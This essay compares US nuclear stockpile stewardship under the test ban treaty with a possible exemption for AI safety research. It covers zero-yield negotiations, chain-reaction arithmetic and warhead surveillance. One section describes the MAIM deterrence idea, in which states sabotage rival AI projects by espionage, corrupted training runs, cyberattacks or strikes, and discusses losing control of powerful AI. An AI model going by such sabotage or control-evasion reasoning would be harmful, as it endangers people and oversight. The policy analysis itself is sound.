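# Stockpile stewardship under the nuclear test ban as a model for permitted AI safety research

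## The test ban, stewardship and the question for AI

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of every size, everywhere, but it does not ban nuclear weapons. States that own warheads may still inspect them, simulate them on computers and run laboratory experiments on their materials, as long as none of this work causes a nuclear explosion. The United States calls this work stockpile stewardship and has relied on it instead of testing since the 1990s.

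People who want to restrict dangerous AI development similarly want to stop some work in AI laboratories while safety work continues, and they need a dividing line that a suspicious rival could check. The nuclear states have lived with this kind of division for thirty years, so their experience is worth studying, including the parts that have gone badly.

### Chain reactions and why states tested

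The nuclei of plutonium atoms, and of one form of uranium, can split when a neutron hits them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons, which may split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average, a number physicists write as *k*. If *k* is 0.9, a generation of 1,000 fissions shrinks to about five after fifty generations, but if *k* is 1.1, it grows to more than 117,000. In a weapon, fifty generations take less than a millionth of a second.

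If each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, the material is subcritical and the reaction dies out. If the average is exactly one, the reaction holds steady, as in a power reactor. If it is more than one, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows until something stops it. In a bomb, the reaction stops when the material has blown itself apart.

A warhead's plutonium core is safely subcritical in storage. When the weapon fires, chemical explosives compress the core, which can make it supercritical. In most modern warheads, the resulting nuclear explosion sets off a second, much larger one. If the core fails, the rest of the weapon is useless. The plutonium and the explosives both change as they age, so the concern behind stewardship is how to know whether a warhead built decades ago still works.

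The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008), a briefing for the US Congress, gives weapons development as the main purpose of testing, followed by safety, weapons physics, confidence in the stockpile and the certification of modified designs. Checking old warheads was a minor reason, although exploding one was the obvious way to do it. Tests also kept designers in practice and showed adversaries that the American deterrent was real.

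Some items on that list maintain existing weapons and others advance weapons development, though a single explosion could serve both purposes. A ban on explosions prevents both uses. Stewardship is meant to maintain the weapons by other means, and much of the argument about it is over whether it also allows some of the advances.

### Partial bans, a moratorium and a treaty in limbo

Governments reached the full ban by stages. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a comprehensive treaty, and one of their disagreements was over the number of on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of that year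 avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground testing continued for another three decades.

Two agreements of the 1970s then capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The 1974 treaty covered weapons tests, and the 1976 treaty covered explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Neither entered into force until 1990. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American testing, starting that October, and President Clinton kept extending it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Clinton at first had in mind a treaty of limited duration that would still allow very small explosions. In 1995 he chose a permanent ban at zero yield, meaning, roughly, no self-sustaining chain reaction. He signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later.

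American support for these bans was conditional. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the limited treaty on condition that the country pursue an aggressive programme of underground tests. In 1995 Clinton attached six conditions to the comprehensive treaty. The first was a stewardship programme, which Congress had already ordered. The last was that the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify a key type of warhead as safe or reliable. The permitted work was therefore part of the bargain from the start and helped make the ban acceptable to the people who had to live under it. A similar bargain may be necessary with AI developers and the governments behind them.

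The treaty is still not in force. As of July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO, and the totals were the same in late September. Tonga joined most recently, signing and ratifying on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty can enter into force only when all 44 states on a list of those with nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

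The ban has largely held even though the treaty is not in force. States have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996. India and Pakistan accounted for four of these, all in 1998, and North Korea for the other six, the last in September 2017.

The past year has put that record under strain. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon denied any plan to resume nuclear testing, and a year later none had taken place. The administration also accuses Russia and China of secret, very small tests. Both deny it, and nobody has independently confirmed the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). At a meeting on 31 August 2026, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu warned that any return to testing would risk "reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights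 nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

### Models, training runs and two kinds of research

A current AI model is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that finds these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the outputs. Its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run broadly, to include both the first long run on huge datasets and every later round of adjustment that changes the weights.

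A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses a different definition: highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The two definitions mostly cover the same systems today, but they diverge over time because a dangerous model remains dangerous after better ones overtake it. Anyone drafting a rule would have to choose between them.

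Capability research tries to make models able to do more, or to do the same with less computation. It includes new training algorithms, new model designs and better data. Safety research tries to make models reliable, so that they behave as intended in unfamiliar situations; understandable, so that people can find out why they did something; and controllable, so that people can correct, contain or shut them down. All three goals still need a lot of work. Scher and colleagues observe that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and they doubt that developers will solve this problem before they build something far beyond human ability.

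Safety research and capabilities research overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, is a safety result that also makes the model a better product. This overlap is closer than any between permitted and banned work under the treaty's definition of an explosion, and it is where the comparison with stewardship is most likely to fail.

### Deterring AI projects

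Two kinds of restraint on AI could raise the question of an exemption. One is an agreed ban. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted a treaty that would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence (AI much better than people at nearly every mental task).

The other sort needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state watching a rival race for dominance in AI. The rival could lose control of a very powerful system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to everyone else, so the watching state has reason to wreck the project first. It can start with espionage and covert corruption of training runs, move up to open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres. Since every major power can reason like this,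 none can expect to finish such a project undisturbed. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers.

It is uncertain whether deterrence would hold. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that deterrence needs red lines that each side can monitor and has communicated to the other. They consider it an open research question which AI activities could serve as red lines. In the meantime, the standard is whatever a rival fears. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if any one rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk.

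Under that standard, a government running a large safety project cannot tell whether it is a target. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use, and their example of acceptable use is a data centre that only serves consumers. They do not mention safety research in that passage. Yet the most useful safety research may well need frontier models, many chips and people who know how to train such systems, and a rival's intelligence service will be watching all of these.

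*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the standoff to postpone superintelligence, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts the extra time for solving key technical problems among the benefits of deterrence. Rivals would waste much of that time if they treated all frontier work as a legitimate target, because they would also stop the people working on those problems. Barnett and Scher warn that even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, they could still rush into building a system that nobody controls, so the problems would still need solving. But if rivals spared any project whose owners described it as safety research, every project would soon be described that way and the threat would deter nobody.

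Under MAIM, a state may fear both that a rival will lose control of a powerful AI system and that the rival will stay in control of it. Good safety research eases the first fear but may increase the second, because a state that knows how to control such a system has one less reason not to build it. A government could therefore want to stop a rival's safety programme even if it were convinced that the programme was exactly what it appeared to be. Nuclear states already tolerate a similar problem, since each side's stewardship maintains the weapons that threaten the other.

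### The comparison

The CTBT bans one event, a nuclear explosion, and permits the work around it. An AI rule that did the same would have to name an event or activity to ban, perhaps a training run beyond a certain size, and include a safety exemption, a provision that frees safety research from the ban or from the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nobody can run repeated large-scale trials of the later stages of automated AI research without risking disaster. Weapons scientists under a test ban face a similar problem, since they have to build confidence about an event they aren't allowed to stage. But they can check their simulations against decades of test results, and no such archive exists for AI systems more powerful than any yet built.

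Scholars have often looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz reviews 43 such works, and common precedents in them include the failed postwar plan to put atomic energy under international control, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The review does not discuss stewardship as a precedent. Hatz does argue that unlikely comparisons are worth trying, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

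*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states check compliance with three families of nuclear agreement, including test bans. The strongest widely used system in each family had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. This made Baker cautiously optimistic about verifying an AI treaty. The difficulties would fall to a level that states have managed before if engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and if states set up a limited inspection system early and expand it later. The study covers training on thousands of specialised chips, and explicitly leaves aside whether an AI treaty would be desirable and what else might make one fail.

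Daley, writing in August 2026, is more worried, mainly because better monitoring can also mean better spying. He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways of thinking about inspection and doubt, but some of its treaties depended on rough parity and shared vulnerability, which may be absent in a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs and allow them to be monitored. Development would continue under that agreement, so the question of an exemption hardly comes up.

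Both use the test ban to examine how one state can catch another cheating, but not what a state should remain free to do. The second question has a long documentary record for nuclear weapons, but applying that record to AI safety research must rely largely on inference.

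## What zero yield means

Article I contains the treaty's central obligation. Each state promises never to conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). It must also prohibit and prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and it may not cause, encourage or take part in one anywhere else. For example, a government that paid a company to explode a nuclear bomb in another country would break the treaty.

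The article doesn't list the places where explosions are banned. The 1963 treaty listed the atmosphere, space and the sea, and Russia at first wanted to copy that list and add "underground". This aroused some suspicion because a very small test could in theory take place inside a reinforced building, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The phrase "any other nuclear explosion" also dates from 1963, when negotiators added it so that nobody could pass off a weapons test as excavation. China still spent much of the 1990s negotiation asking for an exception for peaceful explosions. It settled for a clause that lets a later conference consider the idea, but only by consensus, so any one member can block it.

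The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so it is unclear from Article I alone whether an experiment that releases as much nuclear energy as a firecracker would count as one.

### Why the negotiators left out a definition

The Clinton administration explained the omission in the analysis it sent to the Senate with the treaty (available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*). American negotiators had decided at the outset that a technical definition of a nuclear explosion was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The analysis adds that the treaty bans only nuclear explosions, and that some activities that release nuclear energy are not explosions.

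According to UNIDIR, in 1994 the United States, Russia, Britain and France all wanted the test ban left somewhat ambiguous, because that would let them continue very small tests in the name of safety and reliability. China wanted exact definitions because it feared that countries with better technology would gain more from any loophole.

In June 1995, India proposed a definition that would have banned "any release of nuclear energy caused by the assembly or compression" of nuclear material. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly derided the draft. It was flawed, since it would have allowed peaceful explosions, which India said it opposed, and banned a kind of laser experiment that India wanted to develop. India offered to revise it and asked the sceptics for help, but no Western delegation replied.

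They preferred a formula that Australia had proposed in March 1995, which contained the ten words now in Article I. The United States and Britain supported this wording that spring, while they still claimed the right to small nuclear tests, so both thought it allowed such tests. By mid-September both said it banned them. The text had not changed, so the zero-yield standard must come from what governments have said about it.

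### Bargaining over small yields

The talks took place from 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, but the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) discussed exemptions among themselves, calling them "activities not prohibited". The main candidate for exemption was the hydronuclear test, in which explosives push nuclear material slightly past criticality, producing a very small nuclear yield. Arnett, who reviewed the 1994 talks for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that at the end of that year every participant agreed that the ban should have no yield threshold, but they had still not settled whether it covered hydronuclear experiments.

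In 1993 the Clinton administration debated a treaty that would allow nuclear explosions of up to one kiloton. It chose a comprehensive ban instead, and then counted any yield up to the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms (four pounds) of TNT as zero. The limit came from a safety rule for warheads. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accident such as a fall or a bullet strike has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above that limit. American officials regarded the figure as a margin for error. Other governments thought it was a threshold that suited the United States, which was believed to have instruments good enough to learn a lot about weapon design from such small yields.

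The other powers wanted more:

| State | Yield it wanted to keep (TNT equivalent) | Move to zero |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | 11 August 1995 |
| Britain | about 45 kg | 14 September 1995 |
| Russia | 10 tons | 14 May 1996 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | 10 August 1995 |
| China | officially none, reportedly about 500 tons if others kept a threshold | dropped its rival wording by the end of March 1996 |

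The American and Russian figures are secure because both appear in an August 1995 letter from Clinton to Boris Yeltsin, now declassified in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (1995). The British and French figures are weaker because they come from outside accounts of private meetings. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), written during the talks, gives 40 to 50 kilograms for Britain and the same French range as UNIDIR. ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, describes Russia and France together pushing for 10 to 200 tons. The Chinese figure is the least certain.

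Britain and France also wanted an explicit right to test in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one safety test every five or ten years. China, Russia and the United States opposed this, apparently because nobody could verify that a safety test was not also improving a design. India and Pakistan answered that a weapon of doubtful safety should be eliminated. Britain and France withdrew the proposal on 6 April 1995.

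For a while that summer, the threshold proposed by the United States looked more likely to rise than fall. The Pentagon, which had earlier wanted a kiloton, pressed for 500 tons as a compromise. But China had just tested, France had announced that it would resume testing in the Pacific, and protests and boycotts of French wine were spreading. States without nuclear weapons, some of which had been ready to overlook tiny experiments a year before, now rejected any threshold.

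The technical case for a threshold also weakened. A panel of 14 scientists from JASON, a group that advises the US government, reported in early August; four of them were weapon designers. According to Hafemeister's *Summing Up*, the panel unanimously concluded that tests below 500 tons would add only slightly to confidence in American warheads, and much less than the stewardship programme would. It did see value in experiments with explosives and nuclear material that stopped short of criticality.

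France's ambassador endorsed the Australian wording on 10 August 1995 and spoke of a "truly comprehensive prohibition". Six days later France confirmed that this meant true zero. Clinton announced the American decision on 11 August. A limit of zero applied to every country equally, and his letter to Yeltsin explained the decision partly as a matter of fairness. He wrote that countries without nuclear weapons would refuse to sign a treaty that let the five nuclear-weapon states keep testing at ten tons, and that giving everyone the same allowance would help countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty develop weapons. He also acknowledged complaints that the four-pound limit gave the United States an advantage, and said he disagreed with them but was prepared to take them into account.

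Britain had no test site of its own and followed within five weeks. Russia was furious, according to UNIDIR, and took longer. In October 1995 Clinton announced, with Yeltsin nodding beside him, that they both supported zero yield, but Russia did not formally accept it until 14 May 1996. That day Ambassador Grigori Berdennikov told the conference that Russia had always argued against thresholds, which surprised some of his colleagues. China made much the same claim, with better reason. It agreed to remove the phrase "release of nuclear energy" from its own proposal because the others now seemed to understand the Australian text to mean zero yield.

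It is harder to establish how exact that understanding was. Clinton's announcement was about yield. The British ambassador said the treaty should permit no test explosion involving any release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small", while Berdennikov promised a ban without thresholds. None of these phrases mentions a chain reaction. The American wording that rules out "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind" comes from a 2019 State Department report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

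The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (December 2025) argues more firmly that all the major negotiating parties understand Article I to ban supercritical hydronuclear tests and permit subcritical experiments. The association campaigns for the treaty, but other sources partly support its claim. The Congressional Research Service reports that Britain and France also follow a zero-yield standard, and a Russian deputy foreign minister co-wrote a 2017 essay saying the ban covers explosions "whatever the yield". That phrase doesn't settle what Moscow counts as an explosion, and Washington has questioned whether Russia and China follow the standard.

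### The physics of the line

The American wording puts the line at *k* = 1, the point at which each fission causes on average exactly one more. If *k* is 0.9, a single fission leads on average to 0.9 more, which lead to 0.81, then 0.729, and so on. The total, counting the first fission, is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

For *k* = 0.9 this comes to 10 fissions, and for *k* = 0.99 it comes to 100. The total grows steeply as *k* approaches 1, but it stays finite and proportional to the number of initial fissions. When *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit.

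A subcritical assembly releases far less energy than a growing chain reaction. A yield equal to one kilogram of TNT takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions. A growing reaction that starts from a single fission reaches that total after about 57 doublings. A subcritical assembly at *k* = 0.99 would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ separate starting fissions in the brief time the explosives hold it together, and stray neutrons supply far fewer.

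In an experiment with explosives, *k* rises as the shock compresses the metal and falls as the metal spreads out. A zero-yield experiment must keep *k* below 1 throughout, while a hydronuclear test lets it go slightly above 1 for a very short time. At *k* = 1.01, each doubling takes about seventy generations of fissions, so the metal may spread out after only a few doublings and the yield stays small.

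The same arithmetic makes small yields hard to control. Ten doublings multiply the energy by about a thousand, so ten more than planned would turn a yield of one kilogram into one ton, and another ten would turn it into a kiloton. The United States carried out its hydronuclear experiments underground partly because the yield might be larger than expected. The bargaining positions of 1994 were fairly close together on this scale. The American limit of 1.8 kilograms and the highest French figure of 300 tons differ by a factor of more than 160,000, but that is only about 17 doublings. No point in that range is a natural physical limit, whereas the material's behaviour does change at *k* = 1.

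A few nuclei in any piece of plutonium are always splitting spontaneously, and a subcritical experiment slightly multiplies those fissions, so "zero" cannot mean no nuclear energy at all. Taken literally, India's definition would also have banned subcritical experiments, because compression would have released at least a tiny amount of extra nuclear energy.

### Permitted and banned work

The simplest permitted experiment is a hydrodynamic test with a substitute metal. Explosives compress a mock-up of a warhead's core while X-ray machines photograph it. The test is called hydrodynamic because metal flows like a liquid under such pressure. The substitute metal cannot sustain a chain reaction, so the test clearly has no nuclear yield.

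Subcritical experiments use real plutonium or uranium, usually to study how the material behaves under shock. Garwin (1997), in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, explains that experimenters can keep *k* under 1 by making the assembly so small that enough neutrons escape. The American government also counts subcritical experiments as hydrodynamic experiments, which can confuse readers of official documents.

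Whether laser fusion is permitted depends on containment and an official declaration, not on *k*. Lasers or particle beams heat a pellet a few millimetres across until nuclei in it fuse and rapidly release energy. Garwin notes that the zero-yield rule covers fusion explosions as well as fission explosions, so laser fusion needed a separate justification. The United States relies on its statement at a 1975 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that such a device is not a nuclear explosive if a suitable vessel contains the energy without being destroyed.

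Reactors need a similar allowance. A power reactor runs at *k* = 1 and goes slightly above it whenever the operators raise the power, and a pulse reactor deliberately goes above it for a moment. The American analysis lists both kinds as permitted. A supercritical reaction therefore breaches the ban only when it occurs in something that counts as a test.

The zero-yield standard bans hydronuclear tests, however small, along with full weapons tests and explosions for digging canals. Yet the United States carried out hydronuclear experiments during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. According to a summary of the Los Alamos report *Hydronuclear experiments*, some of the assemblies stayed subcritical and others became very slightly supercritical, in some cases with a slight release of fission energy. The American government evidently thought the moratorium allowed these experiments, but the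 supercritical ones would violate the present standard.

Those experiments also had a safety purpose, and they helped to reveal that some warheads of the time were not one-point safe. Designers could not make some of the necessary changes until full testing resumed at the end of 1961. A zero-yield rule in 1958 would therefore have stopped useful safety work. By 1995 the United States had much less to lose from such a rule, because it had three more decades of tests behind it and JASON was convinced that the old problems had been corrected. A country with newer designs and fewer tests would have had more to lose.

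The treaty allows a good deal of weapons work that produces no nuclear yield. States may design, build and modify warheads, simulate explosions on computers, and even prepare for a test. Several governments wanted a broader ban. Indonesia proposed banning simulation, Iran wanted the test sites closed, and Germany and Sweden wanted to outlaw test preparations. The United States, speaking in effect for all five nuclear powers, replied to Iran that the test sites were also research laboratories. Opponents of a ban on preparations argued that they were hard to define, hard to distinguish from legitimate work, and expensive to verify. The United States also opposed that ban because it wanted to remain able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

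### Who can tell which side an experiment is on

Only the people at the experiment can measure whether *k* passed 1. According to Garwin, two subcritical experiments in Nevada in 1997 used instruments that could detect a yield below one milligram of TNT, and found none. That doesn't quite prove that *k* stayed below 1. A milligram corresponds to about 150 billion fissions, or 37 doublings, so a reaction could go past criticality, double 25 times and die without releasing enough energy to be detected. The experimenters can rule this out by counting neutrons and knowing exactly how much plutonium they used, but a foreign government has neither figure unless they share it.

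On the day he chose zero, Clinton conceded in his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) that American monitoring would not detect very low-yield tests "with high confidence". During 1994, supporters of hydronuclear experiments had used this weakness as an argument for permitting them. From early 1995, opponents used it as an argument for banning them. At a test site, preparations for a hydronuclear experiment can look like preparations for a full underground test, so allowing the first would give cover to the second. The opponents had the better argument. A threshold of zero does not make evidence of a small nuclear explosion any easier to get, but such evidence is enough to show a violation, whereas a threshold of ten tons would leave room for dispute about the explosion's size.

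The treaty provides ways to handle an accusation. A state can ask another to clarify what it is doing or request an on-site inspection. The draft of spring 1996 sent disputes to consultation or to the treaty organisation's Executive Council, with the International Court of Justice available if necessary. None of these procedures can be used until the treaty enters into force. Even then, a council or court with measurements from the site could not compare them with a definition of a nuclear explosion, because the treaty doesn't contain one. It would have to rely on national statements from 1995 and 1996, which use different words, and on private talks among the five that left no agreed public record.

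The five nuclear powers could reduce the doubt without waiting for the treaty. The Arms Control Association wants them to hold technical talks on ways to reassure one another about very low-yield tests at their old test sites. In October 1995 the White House drafted a related offer to Russia for the two countries' scientists to work together on lasers, the aging of materials and inspection techniques. The draft rules limited the cooperation to unclassified work and barred anything with direct applications to weapon design. Those limits would probably have excluded the experiments with plutonium and explosives that each side had most reason to worry about.

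## How the United States maintains warheads without testing

Under the zero-yield rule, American scientists can no longer detonate a whole warhead to see whether it works, so they judge it from its parts. Technicians take sample warheads apart and look for damage. Laboratories run experiments on the materials, and designers use the results to improve computer simulations, which they check against the records of old nuclear tests. Factories replace parts that are wearing out. The laboratory directors report to the president each year on the state of the weapons.

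The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, runs this programme. It has about 59,000 contractor staff at eight sites, according to an audit for Congress, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). Los Alamos and Livermore, two of its three weapons laboratories, design the nuclear parts. The third, Sandia, does most of the work on the other parts.

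Nearly all of a warhead's parts are outside the nuclear subsystem, which is the only part the test ban restricts. A modern American weapon has about 6,000 components, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The nuclear subsystem contains the primary (the first stage, built around a plutonium core called the pit) and the much more powerful secondary. Engineers can still test the other parts, such as the fuses, batteries, firing circuits and parachutes, as often as they like. These parts also determine the official reliability figures, because the laboratories have traditionally certified that the nuclear subsystem will work every time if the parts feeding it work within their tolerances. Under stewardship, the laboratories have to show that this is still true of a forty-year-old warhead.

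### Taking warheads apart

The cycle starts with a random sample. In the system that the Academy described in 2002, technicians withdraw 22 warheads of each type every two years, or 21 if fewer than 500 exist. The sample size comes from a statistical target: if a tenth of the warheads of one type share a flaw, there should be a 90 percent chance of finding it. When 10 percent are flawed, the chance that 22 randomly chosen warheads are all sound is

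0.9²² ≈ 0.098,

so the sample has slightly more than a 90 percent chance of including a flawed one. It is much less useful against rare flaws. If only 1 percent of the warheads are flawed, one round has about a 20 percent chance of including one, and five rounds over ten years have about a 67 percent chance.

Technicians take all the sampled warheads apart and inspect them, and each year they cut up the nuclear components of one warhead of each type. They test whether the non-nuclear parts from about 70 percent of the sample work. They rebuild the other 30 percent with instruments in place of the nuclear subsystem, and the military flies them on missiles or drops them from aircraft. These tests can cover every step from arming the weapon to setting off the primary's chemical explosive.

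Nuclear testing never came close to this coverage. The stockpile had eight nuclear designs in 2002, so exploding 22 warheads of each every two years would have taken 88 tests a year. The United States averaged about 22 a year from 1945 to 1992, for all purposes. In the last decade of testing, it set aside one test a year to check a stockpile weapon. All but two of those tests used newly built warheads, so they revealed manufacturing faults but very little about ageing. The Academy concluded that inspection had always been the main source of confidence in deployed weapons. This is a good answer to the common objection that nobody can trust old weapons without occasionally exploding one, because the government hardly ever exploded old weapons to check them when testing was allowed.

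The National Research Council's follow-up study, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), warned that recent warhead surveillance had not supplied the amounts and kinds of data that future assessments would need.

### Experiments on the materials

Inspectors can find cracks and corrosion in a part, but they need experiments to learn how it will behave when explosives crush it. The main American machine for photographing these hydrodynamic tests, the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility at Los Alamos, fires X-rays through an imploding mock-up from two directions so designers can check whether its shape matches the predicted one. But the mock-up contains a substitute metal, and no substitute behaves exactly like plutonium.

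Subcritical experiments, which the zero-yield standard permits, fill part of this gap. They take place about 290 metres under the Nevada desert, in a complex the government originally intended for nuclear tests. Teams used to carry out each experiment in an alcove or borehole they could never use again. They now use a strong steel vessel in an isolated room, where an X-ray machine called Cygnus takes at least two pictures of a small amount of plutonium as a shock wave passes through it.

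The pace of subcritical experiments is slow. Kimball (2024), in *A Former Nuclear Test Site’s New Role*, reported that 33 had been conducted as of November 2023, and that each took about five years from first plans to execution. The Congressional Research Service put the total at 34 in August 2025, an increase of one in about twenty months. NNSA's goal is three a year by the end of the decade.

Two more powerful machines are under construction in the same tunnels. Scorpius will take sharper X-ray images at several moments of an implosion. Zeus will send neutrons into the plutonium and measure how the chain reaction dies away, which reveals how close the material came to criticality. GAO gives completion dates between 2030 and 2033 for the projects behind them. Smaller experiments supply data much faster. At a Nevada facility called JASPER, a gas gun fires projectiles at plutonium samples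 to measure how the metal responds to a shock. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) reports that the JASPER team had completed 193 shots in twenty years.

None of these experiments gets as hot as an exploding weapon. The National Ignition Facility, Livermore's 192-beam fusion laser, reaches such temperatures for an instant in a very small volume. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) reports that the facility achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, meaning that the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered. That shot produced 3.15 megajoules, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. The record is now 8.6 megajoules from a little over 2 megajoules of laser light, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) dates to 7 April 2025. The record shot released as much energy as about two kilograms of TNT,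 slightly more than the four pounds (1.8 kilograms) that American negotiators once wanted to treat as zero yield.

The laboratory has begun to use these shots to check whether warhead parts would still work after exposure to radiation from another nuclear explosion nearby. Engineers once had to expose the parts to a real explosion in an underground test. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, the facility's director, Brunton (2026), reports that a recent ignition shot helped to certify a new warhead, the W87-1, against this kind of damage. He also reports that damaged optics had forced operators to limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules, below the energy of the record shot, during repairs.

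The laboratories certified the stockpile every year for decades before the first ignition, so the existing arsenal's reliability cannot be credited to these machines. In 2002 the Academy warned against making confidence in the stockpile appear to depend on the big new facilities, because their costs could crowd out inspection and manufacturing. NNSA takes a similar view of subcritical experiments. Marvin Adams, then its head of defence programmes, told Kimball's group that they were not "needed" for confidence in today's warheads but would help support certification well into the future.

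### Simulations and the archive of tests

Designers combine all these measurements in simulations. The simulations track the shock from the chemical explosive into the plutonium, then the growth of the chain reaction, and then the flow of energy into the secondary. NNSA's newest machine for this work is El Capitan at Livermore, an exascale computer, meaning it can carry out at least a billion billion operations a second. NNSA described it in 2024 as the fastest computer in the world. Another machine, Crossroads, serves all three laboratories.

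Weapon designers used simulation before the test ban. They could not explode a weapon at every temperature and every age of its components, so they tested a few cases and calculated the rest. Now that they can no longer order another test to check a calculation, they simulate a past test and compare the result with the recorded yield and instrument readings.

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count. According to the Academy, the most relevant to maintaining today's warheads date from the late 1970s onwards, because many of these bear directly on current designs and had good instruments. Only a small fraction of the designs that the laboratories exploded were identical to warheads that entered the stockpile, so most of the test data comes from closely related designs.

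A simulation that matches old tests may also be wrong about a warhead older than any that was ever tested, because programmers who can adjust enough of its parameters can make it reproduce every explosion in the archive. Experiments on real materials help because they fix some of those parameters independently. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) gives a related warning that statistical analyses of historical data are risky when the original work was not designed to isolate the effect in question, and says that outside experts should review such analyses rigorously.

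### Expressing confidence as a ratio

Since nobody can observe the final result, designers express their confidence by comparing two estimates. The margin, *M*, is how far they expect a component's performance to exceed what is required. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far off they think that estimate could be. They then check whether *M*/*U* is well above 1, because at 1 the possible error is as large as the whole margin.

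The primary is the most important case, because if its yield is too low the secondary will not deliver its full output and may fail completely. Take an invented warhead whose primary should yield 100 units, while the secondary needs at least 80. The margin is 20. If the designers put the total uncertainty at 8, then

*M*/*U* = 20/8 = 2.5.

The uncertainty has to cover both the primary's real yield and the secondary's real requirement. The requirement is often harder to pin down, and the Academy found that in many cases designers knew it only from calculations "of uncertain validity". Suppose the uncertainty is 6.4 units for the yield and 4.8 for the requirement. If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely to both be at their worst at once, so the usual rule combines them as √(6.4² + 4.8²) = 8. If a single mistake in the physics could cause both, it is safer to add them. The total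 is then 11.2, which lowers the ratio to about 1.8 even though the warhead hasn't changed.

Ageing can lower the ratio in two ways. The primary may get weaker, so that its expected yield drops from 100 to 96 and the margin from 20 to 16. Designers may also become less sure of their predictions as the plutonium gets older than any they have studied, so that *U* rises from 8 to 10. Either change alone would bring the ratio down to 2. Together they bring it down to

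16/10 = 1.6.

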